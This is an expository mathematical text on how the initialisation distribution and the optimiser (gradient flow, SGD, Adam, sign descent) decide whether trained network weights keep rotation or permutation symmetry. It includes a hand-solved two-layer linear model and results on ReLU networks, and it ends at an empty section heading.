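Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) give this proof for reorderings of hidden units in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. They were building a model that generates network weights, and needed to know which symmetries the distribution of trained weights has. Their example networks started from PyTorch's uniform default, which is symmetric under reordering but not isotropic. They add that the symmetry belongs to the distribution over all possible runs, and that a finite collection of trained networks need not have it. Nothing in the proof is specific to reorderings, so it also holds for rotations.

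For gradient descent, the second assumption follows from a symmetry of the loss. Suppose $L(gw)=L(w)$ for all $w$, where $g$ is an orthogonal matrix acting on the whole weight vector. Differentiating both sides gives $g^\top\nabla L(gw)=\nabla L(w)$, and multiplying by $g$ gives $\nabla L(gw)=g\nabla L(w)$. Applying $g$ to the weights therefore transforms the gradient, and so the gradient descent step, by $g$ as well.

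The last multiplication works only because $g$ is orthogonal. In a two-layer linear network, for example, doubling the first matrix and halving the second leaves the function unchanged, but it halves the first matrix's gradient and doubles the second's, so gradient descent takes the two networks along different paths. Training can therefore preserve symmetry under rotations of a linear hidden space, but not under all the invertible maps that leave the function unchanged.

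### Linear regression in two bases

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, introduce the argument with linear regression, where the weights form one vector $w$ and the prediction for an input $x$ is $x^\top w$. Put the training inputs in the columns of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors is

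$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta X(X^\top w_t-y).$$

Now imagine a second person who fits the same data but sees everything in another basis. Their inputs are $RX$ and their starting weights $Rw_0$, for some orthogonal matrix $R$. Since $R^\top R=I$, their first step gives

$$Rw_0-\eta RX\big((RX)^\top Rw_0-y\big)=R\big(w_0-\eta X(X^\top w_0-y)\big)=Rw_1.$$

Every later step works the same way, so after $t$ steps the second person has $Rw_t$. The two also make the same prediction for any new input $x$, because $(Rx)^\top Rw_t=x^\top w_t$.

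If the second person draws fresh starting weights instead of rotating the first person's, the predictions still agree in distribution, provided the draw is isotropic. A uniform draw can break the agreement. If no training input has any component along the first two axes, gradient descent never changes the first two weights, so the prediction for a test input of length 1 along the first axis is a uniform draw. Rotating the plane of those two axes by 45 degrees leaves the training data unchanged but moves the test input to a diagonal. Its prediction is then a scaled sum of two uniform draws, which has a triangular distribution.

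### The same argument inside a hidden space

Unlike the rotation in the regression example, rotating a hidden space leaves the data fixed and changes only the weights, so the argument yields a conclusion about the trained weights. For example, a two-layer linear network computes $UV^\top x$, where $V^\top x$ is the hidden vector and each hidden unit corresponds to one column of $U$ and one of $V$. Rotating the hidden space replaces $(U,V)$ with $(UQ,VQ)$, which leaves the product $UV^\top$ unchanged.

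The loss depends on the weights only through the product $M=UV^\top$. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $M$. By the chain rule, the gradient is $GV$ for $U$ and $G^\top U$ for $V$. At the rotated weights, $M$ and therefore $G$ are the same as before, so one step gives

$$UQ-\eta GVQ=(U-\eta GV)Q,\qquad VQ-\eta G^\top UQ=(V-\eta G^\top U)Q.$$

The rotated network has taken the original network's step, rotated by the same $Q$.

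The argument still holds with several common additions to gradient descent. With SGD, each batch has its own $G$, and the argument applies to every batch. Momentum adds up past gradients, all of which carry the same factor $Q$. Weight decay only rescales $UQ$. Gradient clipping depends only on the gradient's length, which $Q$ does not change.

If the initialisation is isotropic, then the final weights $(U_T,V_T)$ have the same distribution as $(U_TQ,V_TQ)$ for every orthogonal $Q$. Both pairs have the same product, so they compute the same function. The symmetry therefore also holds among the runs that learned any particular function, and every orientation of the hidden space is equally likely among those runs.

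The same holds for any network whose loss doesn't change when a hidden space rotates together with the matrices that map into and out of it. Such a rotation preserves the sum of all squared weights, so it acts as an orthogonal matrix on the whole weight vector, and the gradient argument applies. This proves the training claim for the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, provided that SGD starts from independent Gaussian weights and the normalisation layers have no learned scale for each coordinate.

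### Which optimisers and starts go together

The trained distribution is guaranteed to keep a symmetry only if the starting distribution, the loss and the update rule all share it. Li and colleagues identify combinations that meet this condition for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. With Adam or AdaGrad, an older optimiser that also scales each weight's step separately, sign flips meet it if the starting distribution is symmetric about zero, and reorderings meet it if the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. In both cases the training objective may include an $\ell_p$ penalty, which depends on the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weights' absolute values.

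Symmetry under rotations requires stricter conditions: SGD, with or without momentum; independent Gaussian initial weights; and an $\ell_2$ penalty, which depends on the sum of squares. The largest group in the comparison contains all invertible linear maps. It is paired with Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, with no penalty and with weights that start at zero. The weights must start at zero because doubling is an invertible map, and only a vector that is always zero has the same distribution as its double.

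Many common parts of training do not meet the requirements for rotations of a hidden space. The last column of this table gives the symmetry that remains when every other part of training is symmetric under rotation.

| Ingredient | Assumption that fails | Remaining symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform starting weights | The start is the same after rotation | Signed permutations |
| Adam or AdaGrad | The update commutes with rotation | Signed permutations |
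| L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | The loss is the same after rotation | Signed permutations |
| ReLU on each coordinate | The loss is the same after rotation | Reorderings |
| Learned normalisation scale for each coordinate | The loss is the same after rotation, once the scales differ | Signed permutations |

An L1 penalty on the vector (1, 0) is 1, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours weights that lie along the axes. Normalisation scales usually all start at 1, and at that point rotating the other weights leaves the loss unchanged. But each scale's gradient depends on only one coordinate, so the first update makes the scales unequal in a way that depends on the orientation of the hidden space.

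Training preserves even the smaller symmetries only under certain conditions. Piven and colleagues note that Adam preserves the symmetry between hidden units only if its running averages start at zero, interchangeable units share the same settings, and the stopping rule does not depend on the order of the units. If a fixed dropout mask turns off the same units throughout training, only reorderings that leave the mask unchanged remain symmetries.

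When an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but the trained distribution isn't necessarily axis-aligned. Experiments are needed to measure how far Adam, for example, moves a hidden basis towards the axes.

### A theorem about inputs, not hidden units

Li and colleagues prove that when SGD trains a fully connected network from Gaussian weights, applying the same rotation of the input space to all training and test data leaves the distribution of the network's predictions unchanged. The proof requires that some change of the weights can cancel each rotation of the data, that making both changes before an SGD update gives the same result as making them after it, and that the change of weights leaves the distribution of initial weights unchanged.

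Only the first layer's matrix $W_1$ acts directly on the input, and $W_1R^\top Rx=W_1x$, so rotating it cancels the rotation of the data. The later layers may start from any distribution. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, explain why the cancellation continues throughout training. The gradient for a first-layer unit's weight vector is the input $x$ multiplied by a number that depends on $x$ only through its dot products with the first-layer weight vectors. If the inputs and weight vectors rotate together, these dot products stay the same, so the gradient rotates too and the later layers receive the same numbers as before.

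The theorem covers networks of any depth with any activation function, including ReLU. A network can therefore treat all orientations of its inputs alike and still have a privileged hidden basis. The theorem rules out any preference for the input axes that does not come from the data. The trained first-layer weights can still be anisotropic, because on a fixed dataset they will favour whatever directions help with the task.

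Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, state a version that keeps gradient descent as the optimiser and varies only the distribution from which the initial first-layer weights are independently drawn. Training is equivariant to reorderings of the input coordinates under any distribution. It is also equivariant to sign flips if the distribution is symmetric about zero, and to rotations if it is Gaussian. Switching from uniform to Gaussian weights therefore extends the proof from signed permutations to all rotations.

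### What equivariance costs a learner

A learner that treats all rotations of a problem alike cannot exploit the problem's alignment with the axes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple task. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that coordinate.

If the learner has seen fewer than $d/2$ examples, then at least half the time the non-zero coordinate of a new input, say coordinate 17, was zero in all of them. Reflecting coordinate 17 leaves every training example unchanged and turns the new input into its negative. A rotation-equivariant learner must therefore give the new input and its negative the same distribution of predictions. Their labels are opposite, so on average the learner is wrong half the time on such inputs, and at least a quarter of the time overall. A learner that used a single shared weight for all coordinates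 could learn the rule from one example.

The reflection in this argument is also a signed permutation, so Adam with a symmetric start fails in the same way. The task shows that symmetry can make training fail, but it does not distinguish a uniform start from a Gaussian one.

Their main result depends on the full rotation group. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with $2d$ coordinates, and the label indicates which half of the coordinates has the larger sum of squares. Any rotation-equivariant learner needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to bring its error below a certain constant. For a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, the number of examples needed does not grow with $d$.

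The gap arises because Gaussian inputs look the same after any rotation, so a learner that succeeds on this task must succeed equally on all its rotated versions. Specifying a rotation in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit. In a similar experiment, the label recorded which of two colour channels in a 32-by-32 image had the greater total intensity, measured by sums of squares. Convolutional networks consistently outperformed fully connected ones on both Gaussian noise images and photographs.

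Consider the task of telling whether two white pixels in a black row of $d$ pixels are next to each other or one pixel apart. Learners that are equivariant only to reorderings, which include networks trained with Adam, provably need at least $d/10$ examples to reduce their expected error to a quarter.

These bounds apply to small samples. When the task is to find which one of $d$ input features determines the label, a rotation-equivariant learner that has seen $k$ examples has an error of at least $1-k/d$, which is no restriction once $k$ reaches $d$. Warmuth and colleagues show that noise in the labels keeps the disadvantage alive. With $m$ copies of $d$ mutually perpendicular inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is at least

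$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m},$$

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. With 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and noise as strong as the signal, this is about 0.09.

Gradient descent can do much better on the same problem if each weight $w_i$ is the product of two parameters, $u_iv_i$. In the limit of small steps, $w_i$ then moves at its usual speed multiplied by $u_i^2+v_i^2$, so weights that are already large move faster, and one can grow much larger than the rest. Adam and AdaGrad break the rotation symmetry too, but in the cases that Warmuth and colleagues solved, their paths curved away from the sparse solution, and they fitted the noise before the signal. An optimiser can therefore break the rotation symmetry without favouring solutions that lie along the axes.

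The starting distribution can also affect which functions a network learns. Abbe and Boix-Adserà study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and ask when gradient descent can efficiently beat a network that always outputs zero. With independent weights from a distribution symmetric about zero, it can do so only if the target has a noticeable component that is a product of either a few coordinates or nearly all of them. Gradient descent can therefore beat the zero network on the full parity, the product of all the coordinates. Their construction for this case starts each weight at zero with some probability and otherwise at 1 or −1, an axis-aligned distribution. SGD had failed to learn the full parity in earlier experiments with Gaussian starting weights, but Abbe and Boix-Adserà left open whether this failure can be proved inevitable.

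Other limits hold for both isotropic and axis-aligned initialisation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the paper proves that when labels are noisy, SGD cannot efficiently learn the remainder when the sum of the coordinates is divided by 8. The proof needs only sign-flip symmetry, which uniform weights centred on zero also have. According to the paper, real data rarely have the exact symmetries that the lower bounds assume.

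### One very wide network in place of many runs

The trained distribution describes many runs, but in a wide enough network a single run also has a distribution, that of the weights across its units. Maass Martínez and Fontbona (2024), in *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this distribution to describe networks whose output is the average of $N$ separate units. As $N$ grows, SGD approaches a deterministic flow of the distribution.

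If the starting distribution and the average loss are both invariant under a group, the distribution provably stays invariant throughout training. The loss is invariant when the data have the same symmetry. For example, if swapping two input coordinates leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the population of units keeps that symmetry, though individual units need not have it.

The symmetry is only approximate at finite width, because a sample from a symmetric distribution is not itself symmetric. In experiments, networks of 5 to 5,000 units learned to imitate a small network that was symmetric under a swap of coordinates. After training, the population of units was closer to exact symmetry in wider networks.

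### Gradient flow cannot make an axis-aligned start isotropic

These proofs all show that a symmetric start leads to a symmetric result. They do not establish whether training could turn an axis-aligned start into an isotropic distribution of trained weights. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, cannot do this in any finite time.

Gradient flow moves the weights along $dw/dt=-\nabla L(w)$. Assume that the loss is smooth enough for exactly one path to pass through each point, and that it is never negative, so the weights cannot escape to infinity in finite time. Let $\Phi_T$ map the starting weights to the weights at time $T$. Two different starts cannot reach the same weights at time $T$, because two paths would then pass through one point. Running the flow backwards therefore inverts $\Phi_T$ on the set of weights it can reach.

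If the loss is symmetric under rotation, $\Phi_T$ also commutes with rotations. Now suppose that the trained distribution is isotropic. For every rotation $g$,

$$\Phi_T(gw_0)=g\Phi_T(w_0)\overset{d}{=}\Phi_T(w_0).$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi_T$ to both ends gives $gw_0\overset{d}{=}w_0$, so the starting distribution is isotropic too. Together with the first theorem, this means the trained distribution at any finite time is isotropic if and only if the starting distribution is.

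In the simplest example, the loss is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and the weights at time $T$ are $e^{-T}w_0$. By $T=10$ they have shrunk about 22,000-fold. If they were initially uniform over a cube, they are still uniform over a smaller cube, and their excess kurtosis along each axis is still −1.2. Weights from different starting points all reach zero only in the limit of infinite time.

The result carries over to gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, if the learning rate times the largest absolute curvature of the loss is below 1, because each step is then reversible. Larger steps can merge different starting points, and in the example a learning rate of 1 sends all of them to zero in one step. Under SGD, the argument applies separately to each fixed sequence of batches. Averaging over many random sequences could still obscure the influence of the starting point.

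### What could erase a preferred basis

If the initialisation favours some directions, that lack of isotropy persists by default under gradient flow with a rotation-symmetric loss. Removing it would take some additional process.

However, the converse does not determine how large the remaining trace is. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of a weight's final variance comes from its uniform starting value and the rest from an independent Gaussian. Since fourth cumulants add, the weight's excess kurtosis is $-1.2\rho^2$. If half the variance comes from the start, this is −0.3, which is easy to detect. If a tenth does, it is −0.012, which is barely detectable in a sample of a million weights. The expectation that the trace fades quickly may therefore be right about what researchers can measure, particularly in networks whose weights move far from where they began.

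Isotropic noise is one process that removes the trace of the start. If each update also adds an independent Gaussian vector to the weights, training still treats all orientations alike, and the start accounts for a steadily smaller share of the variance. By the same formula, when the noise has contributed as much variance as the start, the excess kurtosis has moved from −1.2 to −0.3. If weight decay also shrinks the start's contribution at every step, its share of the variance tends to zero.

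Noise can randomly change the orientation even after the loss has stopped falling. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyse training with a small learning rate $\eta$ once the weights are close to a continuous set of minima. Isotropic noise moves the weights along this set in a random walk with drift, on a timescale of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or about a million steps at a learning rate of 0.001. When a hidden space has rotation symmetry, the set contains every rotated copy of each solution, so the orientation also changes randomly.

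The noise in ordinary SGD comes from sampling batches and is not isotropic. Rotating the hidden space does not change the loss on any batch, so no batch gradient has a component in a direction that only rotates the space. The same paper also covers label noise, a fresh random error added to the target at each step. In the limit of small learning rates, the random walk along the minima disappears, leaving only a steady drift towards flatter ones. All rotated copies of a solution are equally flat, so this drift neither favours a particular orientation nor randomises it.

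In the infinitely wide networks that Maass Martínez and Fontbona study, if training includes both isotropic noise and a suitable penalty on the weights, then under technical conditions the distribution of units converges to a unique minimiser, whatever distribution it started from. When the loss and the penalty are invariant under a group, that minimiser must be invariant too, because otherwise transforming it would give a second minimiser. The result describes the limit of long training and assumes bounded, differentiable units, an assumption they acknowledge is very restrictive.

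## A small linear network solved by hand

The invariance proofs establish when the trained distribution keeps the symmetry of the start, but they don't give the size of the departure when it does not. For a linear network with one input and one output, both the path of training and the distribution of outcomes can be worked out exactly. The network has $k$ hidden units with incoming weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_k)$ and outgoing weights $a=(a_1,\dots,a_k)$, and it computes

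$$f(x)=(a\cdot w)\,x.$$

The target is $bx$, with slope $b>0$. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, half the mean squared error is $L=\tfrac12(b-a\cdot w)^2$.

The hidden vector for an input $x$ is $xw$, so all hidden vectors lie on one line through the origin, and the direction of $w$ determines the orientation of the hidden space. Rotating $a$ and $w$ together leaves $a\cdot w$ unchanged, so a perfect solution exists for every direction of $w$. We still need to find how often training ends in each direction.

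### The sum grows and the difference shrinks

Write $r=b-a\cdot w$ for the error in the slope. Gradient flow moves the weights along

$$a'=rw,\qquad w'=ra.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

$$(a+w)'=r(a+w),\qquad (a-w)'=-r(a-w).$$

The sum and the difference each change in length but never in direction. As long as the slope is too low, $r$ is positive, so the sum grows and the difference shrinks by the same factor $g$. Since $4\,a\cdot w=|a+w|^2-|a-w|^2$, training reaches the target when

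$$g^2|a_0+w_0|^2-\frac{|a_0-w_0|^2}{g^2}=4b.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $g^2$. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) solves the same model for any width and gives the growth factor throughout training, not only at the end.

If the starting weights are small, the sum has to grow to a length of about $2\sqrt b$, and by then the difference is negligible. Both $a$ and $w$ end up as half the sum, so the learned hidden direction is the direction of $a_0+w_0$.

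For example, take $b=1$, $a_0=(0.03,-0.01)$ and $w_0=(0.01,0.04)$. The sum $a+w$ starts at $(0.04,0.03)$ and grows 40-fold to $(1.6,1.2)$. Training ends with $a=(0.800,0.599)$ and $w=(0.800,0.601)$, both about 37 degrees from the first axis, although $w$ began at 76 degrees and $a$ at −18 degrees.

If both starting vectors are 100 times longer, the sum needs to grow by only 8%, and $w$ ends at 73 degrees, close to where it began. The relative sizes of the two layers also matter. In the extreme case $a_0=0$, the sum and the difference both lie along $w_0$, so $w$ keeps its starting direction exactly, whatever its length. LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its weights, starts with one of the two matrices at zero, as Singh notes. *Get rich quick* (2024) analyses the effect of relative layer size in a similar minimal model, and finds that linear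 networks learn features rapidly only when all layers learn at similar speeds.

PyTorch's defaults come close to this case. The incoming layer has one input, so its weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With 100 hidden units, the outgoing layer has 100 inputs, so its weights are drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring the biases, $w_0$ is about ten times as long as $a_0$. For a target slope of 1, gradient flow typically turns $w$ by a fraction of a degree, so the learned direction is almost the same as the direction of the initial uniform draw.

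SGD preserves these directions. A step on any batch multiplies the sum by $1+\eta\hat r$ and the difference by $1-\eta\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is a single number computed from that batch. Sampling noise and label errors change $\hat r$, so they affect how fast the two vectors grow or shrink, but they cannot turn either vector as long as the steps are small enough to keep both factors positive.

### Why the loss exerts no force on the orientation

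For two hidden units, the rotated copies of a solution form a circle in the four-dimensional space of weights. The loss is the same all the way round, so the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest change, has no component along the circle. One can check this directly. Let $a^\perp$ and $w^\perp$ be $a$ and $w$ after a quarter turn. A small joint rotation moves the weights in the direction $(a^\perp,w^\perp)$, and the velocity of training is $(rw,ra)$. Their dot product is

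$$r\,(w\cdot a^\perp+a\cdot w^\perp)=0,$$

because a quarter turn gives $w\cdot a^\perp=-a\cdot w^\perp$.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove in general that a smooth, connected group of transformations leaves the loss unchanged exactly when the gradient is everywhere perpendicular to the directions in which those transformations move the weights. Training therefore never moves the weights along the set of rotated copies, and the loss does not push a solution towards one orientation over another.

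The individual vectors can still turn. In the small example, $a$ turned 55 degrees anticlockwise and $w$ turned 39 degrees clockwise. The perpendicularity condition only requires that their rates of turning, each multiplied by the vector's squared length, sum to zero at every moment, so the shorter vector turned further.

Rotation symmetry also does not guarantee a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar show that gradient flow has no general counterpart to Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each continuous symmetry in physics. Their example is a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It has four independent one-parameter symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, and the rotation is the symmetry that adds none. In the one-input model, the direction of $a_0+w_0$ is preserved because that model's particular equations change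 the sum only along its own direction.

### How often each direction comes up

With a small start and $k=2$, the learned direction has the same distribution as the angle of $a_0+w_0$. If $a_0$ and $w_0$ are independent Gaussian vectors, each with equal variance in its two coordinates, their sum is isotropic, so every direction has the same probability density, $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.159 per radian.

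Now let $a_0=0$ and draw $w_0$ uniformly from a square centred on the origin. The density in a given direction is proportional to the squared distance from the centre to the edge. At an angle $\theta$ from the nearest axis, where $\theta$ runs from 0 to 45 degrees, it is

$$\frac{1}{8\cos^2\theta},$$

which rises from 0.125 on the axes to 0.25 on the diagonals.

If both vectors are uniform on squares of equal size, each coordinate of the sum has a triangular distribution, which peaks at zero. Integrating over all lengths gives the density

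$$\frac{(1+t^2)(2-t)}{12},\qquad t=\tan\theta.$$

This equals 1/6, or about 0.167, on the axes and the diagonals. It is lowest, at 0.154, about 18 degrees from each axis. Adding two uniform vectors removes most of the unevenness.

| Starting weights | Density on an axis | Density on a diagonal | Runs ending within 22.5° of an axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Gaussian | 0.159 | 0.159 | 50% |
| $a_0=0$, $w_0$ uniform | 0.125 | 0.250 | 41.4% |
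| Both uniform | 0.167 | 0.167 | 49.5% |

An experimenter who only counted the runs in the last column would need about 140 of them to separate 41.4% from 50% by two standard errors, and more than 40,000 to separate 49.5% from 50%. A null result from a few dozen small networks would therefore be weak evidence that the start didn't matter.

Wide networks are more informative because each run supplies many coordinates. With 1,000 hidden units and $a_0=0$, the coordinates of the learned direction are 1,000 rescaled uniform draws, with an excess kurtosis of about −1.2. If both starting vectors are uniform with equal variance, the excess kurtosis is about −0.6. Either departure from a Gaussian would be visible in one trained network of this width. Increasing the width does not remove the effect of the starting distribution in this model, because each learned coordinate is the sum of only two starting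 weights.

### Unequal odds and unreachable directions

The uniform square favours the diagonals, but every direction has positive density, so every orientation of the solution can occur. The bias grows quickly with dimension. When $w_0$ is uniform on a $k$-dimensional cube and $a_0=0$, the density towards a corner is $k^{k/2}$ times the density along an axis, which is 2 times for two units and 100,000 times for ten.

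Initialising with random signs limits the directions the network can learn. If $a_0=0$ and each coordinate of $w_0$ is plus or minus the same number, a network with two hidden units can learn only the four diagonal directions. If the coordinates of $a_0$ are also random signs of the same size, the sum $a_0+w_0$ can point along the axes as well, giving eight possible directions. But in a quarter of the runs $a_0=-w_0$, so the sum is zero. It stays at zero while the difference between $a$ and $w$ shrinks, and the network converges to the zero function instead of learning the target.

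A single coordinate can fail in a similar way. If $a_i$ and $w_i$ are both zero, then $a_i'=rw_i=0$ and $w_i'=ra_i=0$, so unit $i$ stays at zero. This happens because the function has a mirror symmetry, meaning that flipping the signs of $a_i$ and $w_i$ together leaves it unchanged. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives the general rule that, at weights a reflection leaves unchanged, the gradient has no component pointing out of the set of such weights. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) applies the same reflection to the neurons of nonlinear networks whose activation function, like tanh, changes sign when its input does. Batch noise can't move the weights out of this set either, because the symmetry holds for the loss on every batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) calls such sets invariant sets of SGD.

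A sparse start makes this common. If each weight independently has a one-in-ten chance of being non-zero, both weights of a unit are zero with probability 0.81, so about four-fifths of the units in this model never take part. The learned direction lies in the axis-aligned subspace spanned by the remaining units.

Gradient flow does not favour the coordinate axes here. It keeps $a$ and $w$ within the plane spanned by $a_0$ and $w_0$, so every direction perpendicular to that plane stays unused, whether or not it is an axis. With an isotropic start, the unused directions are random, whereas a sparse start leaves particular axes unused because its distribution sets some weights to exactly zero. In a network with many inputs, a unit would stay unused only if all its incoming and outgoing weights started at zero, which is much less likely.

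### Sign descent ends near a corner

Everything so far used gradient flow, which treats all orientations alike. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. In the limit of small steps, with time rescaled, the equations for the model become

$$a_i'=\operatorname{sign}(rw_i),\qquad w_i'=\operatorname{sign}(ra_i).$$

Suppose that $r$ is positive. If $a_i$ and $w_i$ have the same sign, both move away from zero at the same speed. If their signs differ, both move towards zero, and the smaller one crosses first. From then on both have the sign of the larger one, which is the sign of $a_i+w_i$ at the start, and both grow. After this brief sorting, every coordinate of both vectors grows at the same speed. Starting from small weights, $w$ therefore ends near

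$$\sqrt{\frac bk}\,(\pm1,\dots,\pm1),$$

with the signs taken from $a_0+w_0$. Its direction is close to a corner, $(\pm1,\dots,\pm1)/\sqrt k$.

From the small start used earlier, sign descent ends with $w=(0.705,0.715)$, at 45 degrees, while gradient flow ended at 37. If we rotate both starting vectors by 45 degrees, gradient flow's answer rotates with them, to 82 degrees. But both coordinates of the rotated sum are still positive, so sign descent again ends at about 45 degrees instead of rotating to 90.

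With a Gaussian start, each of the $2^k$ corners is equally likely. The trained distribution is unchanged by signed permutations but very far from isotropic, so an isotropic start is not sufficient for an isotropic result. A small uniform start gives practically the same trained distribution, because the signs of $a_0+w_0$ are fair coin flips in both cases. The shape of the trained distribution therefore comes from the optimiser rather than from the shape of the starting distribution.

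This requires initial weights that are small compared with $\sqrt{b/k}$, the distance each weight must move. With 100 units, PyTorch's default initialisation and a target slope of 1, each weight typically moves by only about 0.02 before the error reaches zero, so the coordinates of $w$ stay close to their initial draw from a uniform distribution, even under sign descent.

Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that without its running averages, Adam would take a sign step every time, as it did on the first step in the two-unit example. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) argues that full Adam is also better described as a variant of sign descent than as an approximation of natural gradient descent, which adjusts its steps to the geometry of the model. The match with sign descent is inexact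 because Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to its denominator to keep it from reaching zero. In Singh's formula for the first step, a gradient entry much smaller than $\epsilon$ produces a step proportional to that entry, as in gradient descent.

A smoother version of the sign function would not restore the symmetry. Singh proves that if an update applies one fixed function to each entry of the current gradient, it can commute with all rotations only if that function is linear. More generally, an update that depends only on the current gradient commutes with rotations exactly when it has the form $H(GG^\top)G$. Here $G$ is the gradient matrix and $H$ is any matrix computed from $GG^\top$, which does not change when the hidden space is rotated. For a single vector such as $a$, the update must therefore be the gradient multiplied by a number that depends on the gradient's length.

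The preference for corners also appears in a two-layer ReLU classifier studied by Vasudeva and colleagues, which has two inputs and fixed output weights and is trained on Gaussian clusters. Under gradient flow, every neuron's incoming weights end up along the first input axis, the direction that separates the two classes. Under sign descent from a small initialisation, neurons with positive output weights end up along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ or $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, depending on which side of the first axis they started. Neurons with negative output weights end up along $(-1,0)$, because their updates alternate between two corners and average to that direction. These corners are in the input space, where the data can also make the axes special.

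In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotate the data to separate the optimiser's influence from the data's. Gradient descent's decision boundary rotates with the points, but sign descent's does not. They prove that for any non-trivial rotation there is a dataset on which sign descent learns a bent boundary before the rotation and the straight line $x_1=-x_2$ after it.

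The solved model shows that a coordinate-wise optimiser can make the outcome depend on the basis, but it does not explain the few very large coordinates that researchers find in transformers. At a corner, all coordinates have the same size, so with roughly equal numbers of each sign their excess kurtosis is about −2, the lowest possible value. A few very large coordinates make it strongly positive instead. These large coordinates must come from something else about transformers or their data.

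### The same sum in a ReLU network

A ReLU in the hidden layer removes the rotation symmetry, but the starting sum still determines part of the outcome. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network without biases that learns a linear target from Gaussian inputs. The target, called the teacher, is $\beta\,\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is a unit vector.

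Two neurons are enough to represent the teacher. One has incoming weights along $\theta$ and a positive output weight, the other has incoming weights along $-\theta$ and a negative output weight, and each handles half of the inputs. With only two neurons, an exact fit requires these directions. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) had already analysed training in that case. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many exact fits in which no neuron points along $\theta$ or $-\theta$. For example, two pairs of opposite neurons can lie along two oblique lines, with linear contributions that add up to the teacher. All these fits have zero loss and zero gradient, so SGD started at any of them would stay there.

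Their first theorem shows that SGD nevertheless avoids the oblique fits when it starts from small enough weights. SGD trains both layers on one example at a time, drawn from a fixed dataset. With high probability, each neuron's incoming weights turn towards $\theta$ if its output weight is positive and towards $-\theta$ if its output weight is negative. The weights then grow until the network fits the teacher.

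The neurons turn first because the network's output is negligible early in training, so the error is almost entirely the teacher's signal. A neuron receives that signal only on the half of the inputs that activate it. For Gaussian inputs, the average of $(\theta\cdot x)\,x$ over those inputs, counting the others as zero, is $\theta/2$ whichever way the neuron points. Every neuron with a positive output weight is therefore pulled along $\theta$, even if it starts nearly perpendicular to $\theta$.

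The second theorem concerns how the neurons divide the work. For neuron $j$, let $A_j$ be the size of its output weight and $B_j$ the component of its incoming weights along its target direction, $\theta$ or $-\theta$. In the early phase each grows in proportion to the other, just as $a$ and $w$ do in the linear model. So $A_j+B_j$ grows and $A_j-B_j$ shrinks. Among neurons with the same output sign, neuron $j$'s share of the fitted function is close to

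$$\frac{(A_j+B_j)^2}{\sum_i(A_i+B_i)^2},$$

computed from the starting weights. The shares are settled while the neurons align and barely change as the network grows. The linear model has the same rule, with unit $i$ supplying a share $(a_i+w_i)^2/|a+w|^2$ of the slope. In the small example the shares are 64% and 36%.

In a run with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, the largest angle between a neuron and its target direction first fell below 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, at step 3,540. The loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440. To test the predicted shares, Tsikouras and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64, all with 20 inputs. The logarithms of the predicted and final shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width, and the median error was at most about 9%.

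In this network, the teacher fixes the two directions a neuron can respond to, and the sign of the neuron's output weight decides between them, so what a neuron responds to is not an accident of initialisation. A researcher who labelled the neurons one by one would give the same label to all those with the same output sign. The rest of the initialisation affects only the strength of each neuron's response. Once aligned, neurons with the same output sign are active on practically the same inputs. The ReLU leaves their values unchanged on those inputs, so as a group they behave much like the linear model. Weight can be redistributed among them without changing the function, provided that no output weight changes sign.

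The theorem assumes a more regular start than a plain Gaussian or uniform draw. Weight sizes may differ between neurons by at most 25%, and no neuron may begin more than 120 degrees from its target direction. This keeps $A_j+B_j$ well above zero, so every neuron grows. The cases of larger initial weights and more complicated targets remain open, and the theorem does not compare isotropic with axis-aligned starts.

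In the formula for the shares, $B_j$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's incoming weights, so it is nearly Gaussian under either kind of start if $\theta$ draws on many inputs about equally. $A_j$ is the size of a single output weight, which is not averaged with others before it enters the sum. A uniform distribution of output weights would therefore affect the trained shares mainly through $A_j$, however many inputs the network has.

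## Experiments that change the optimiser or rotate the network

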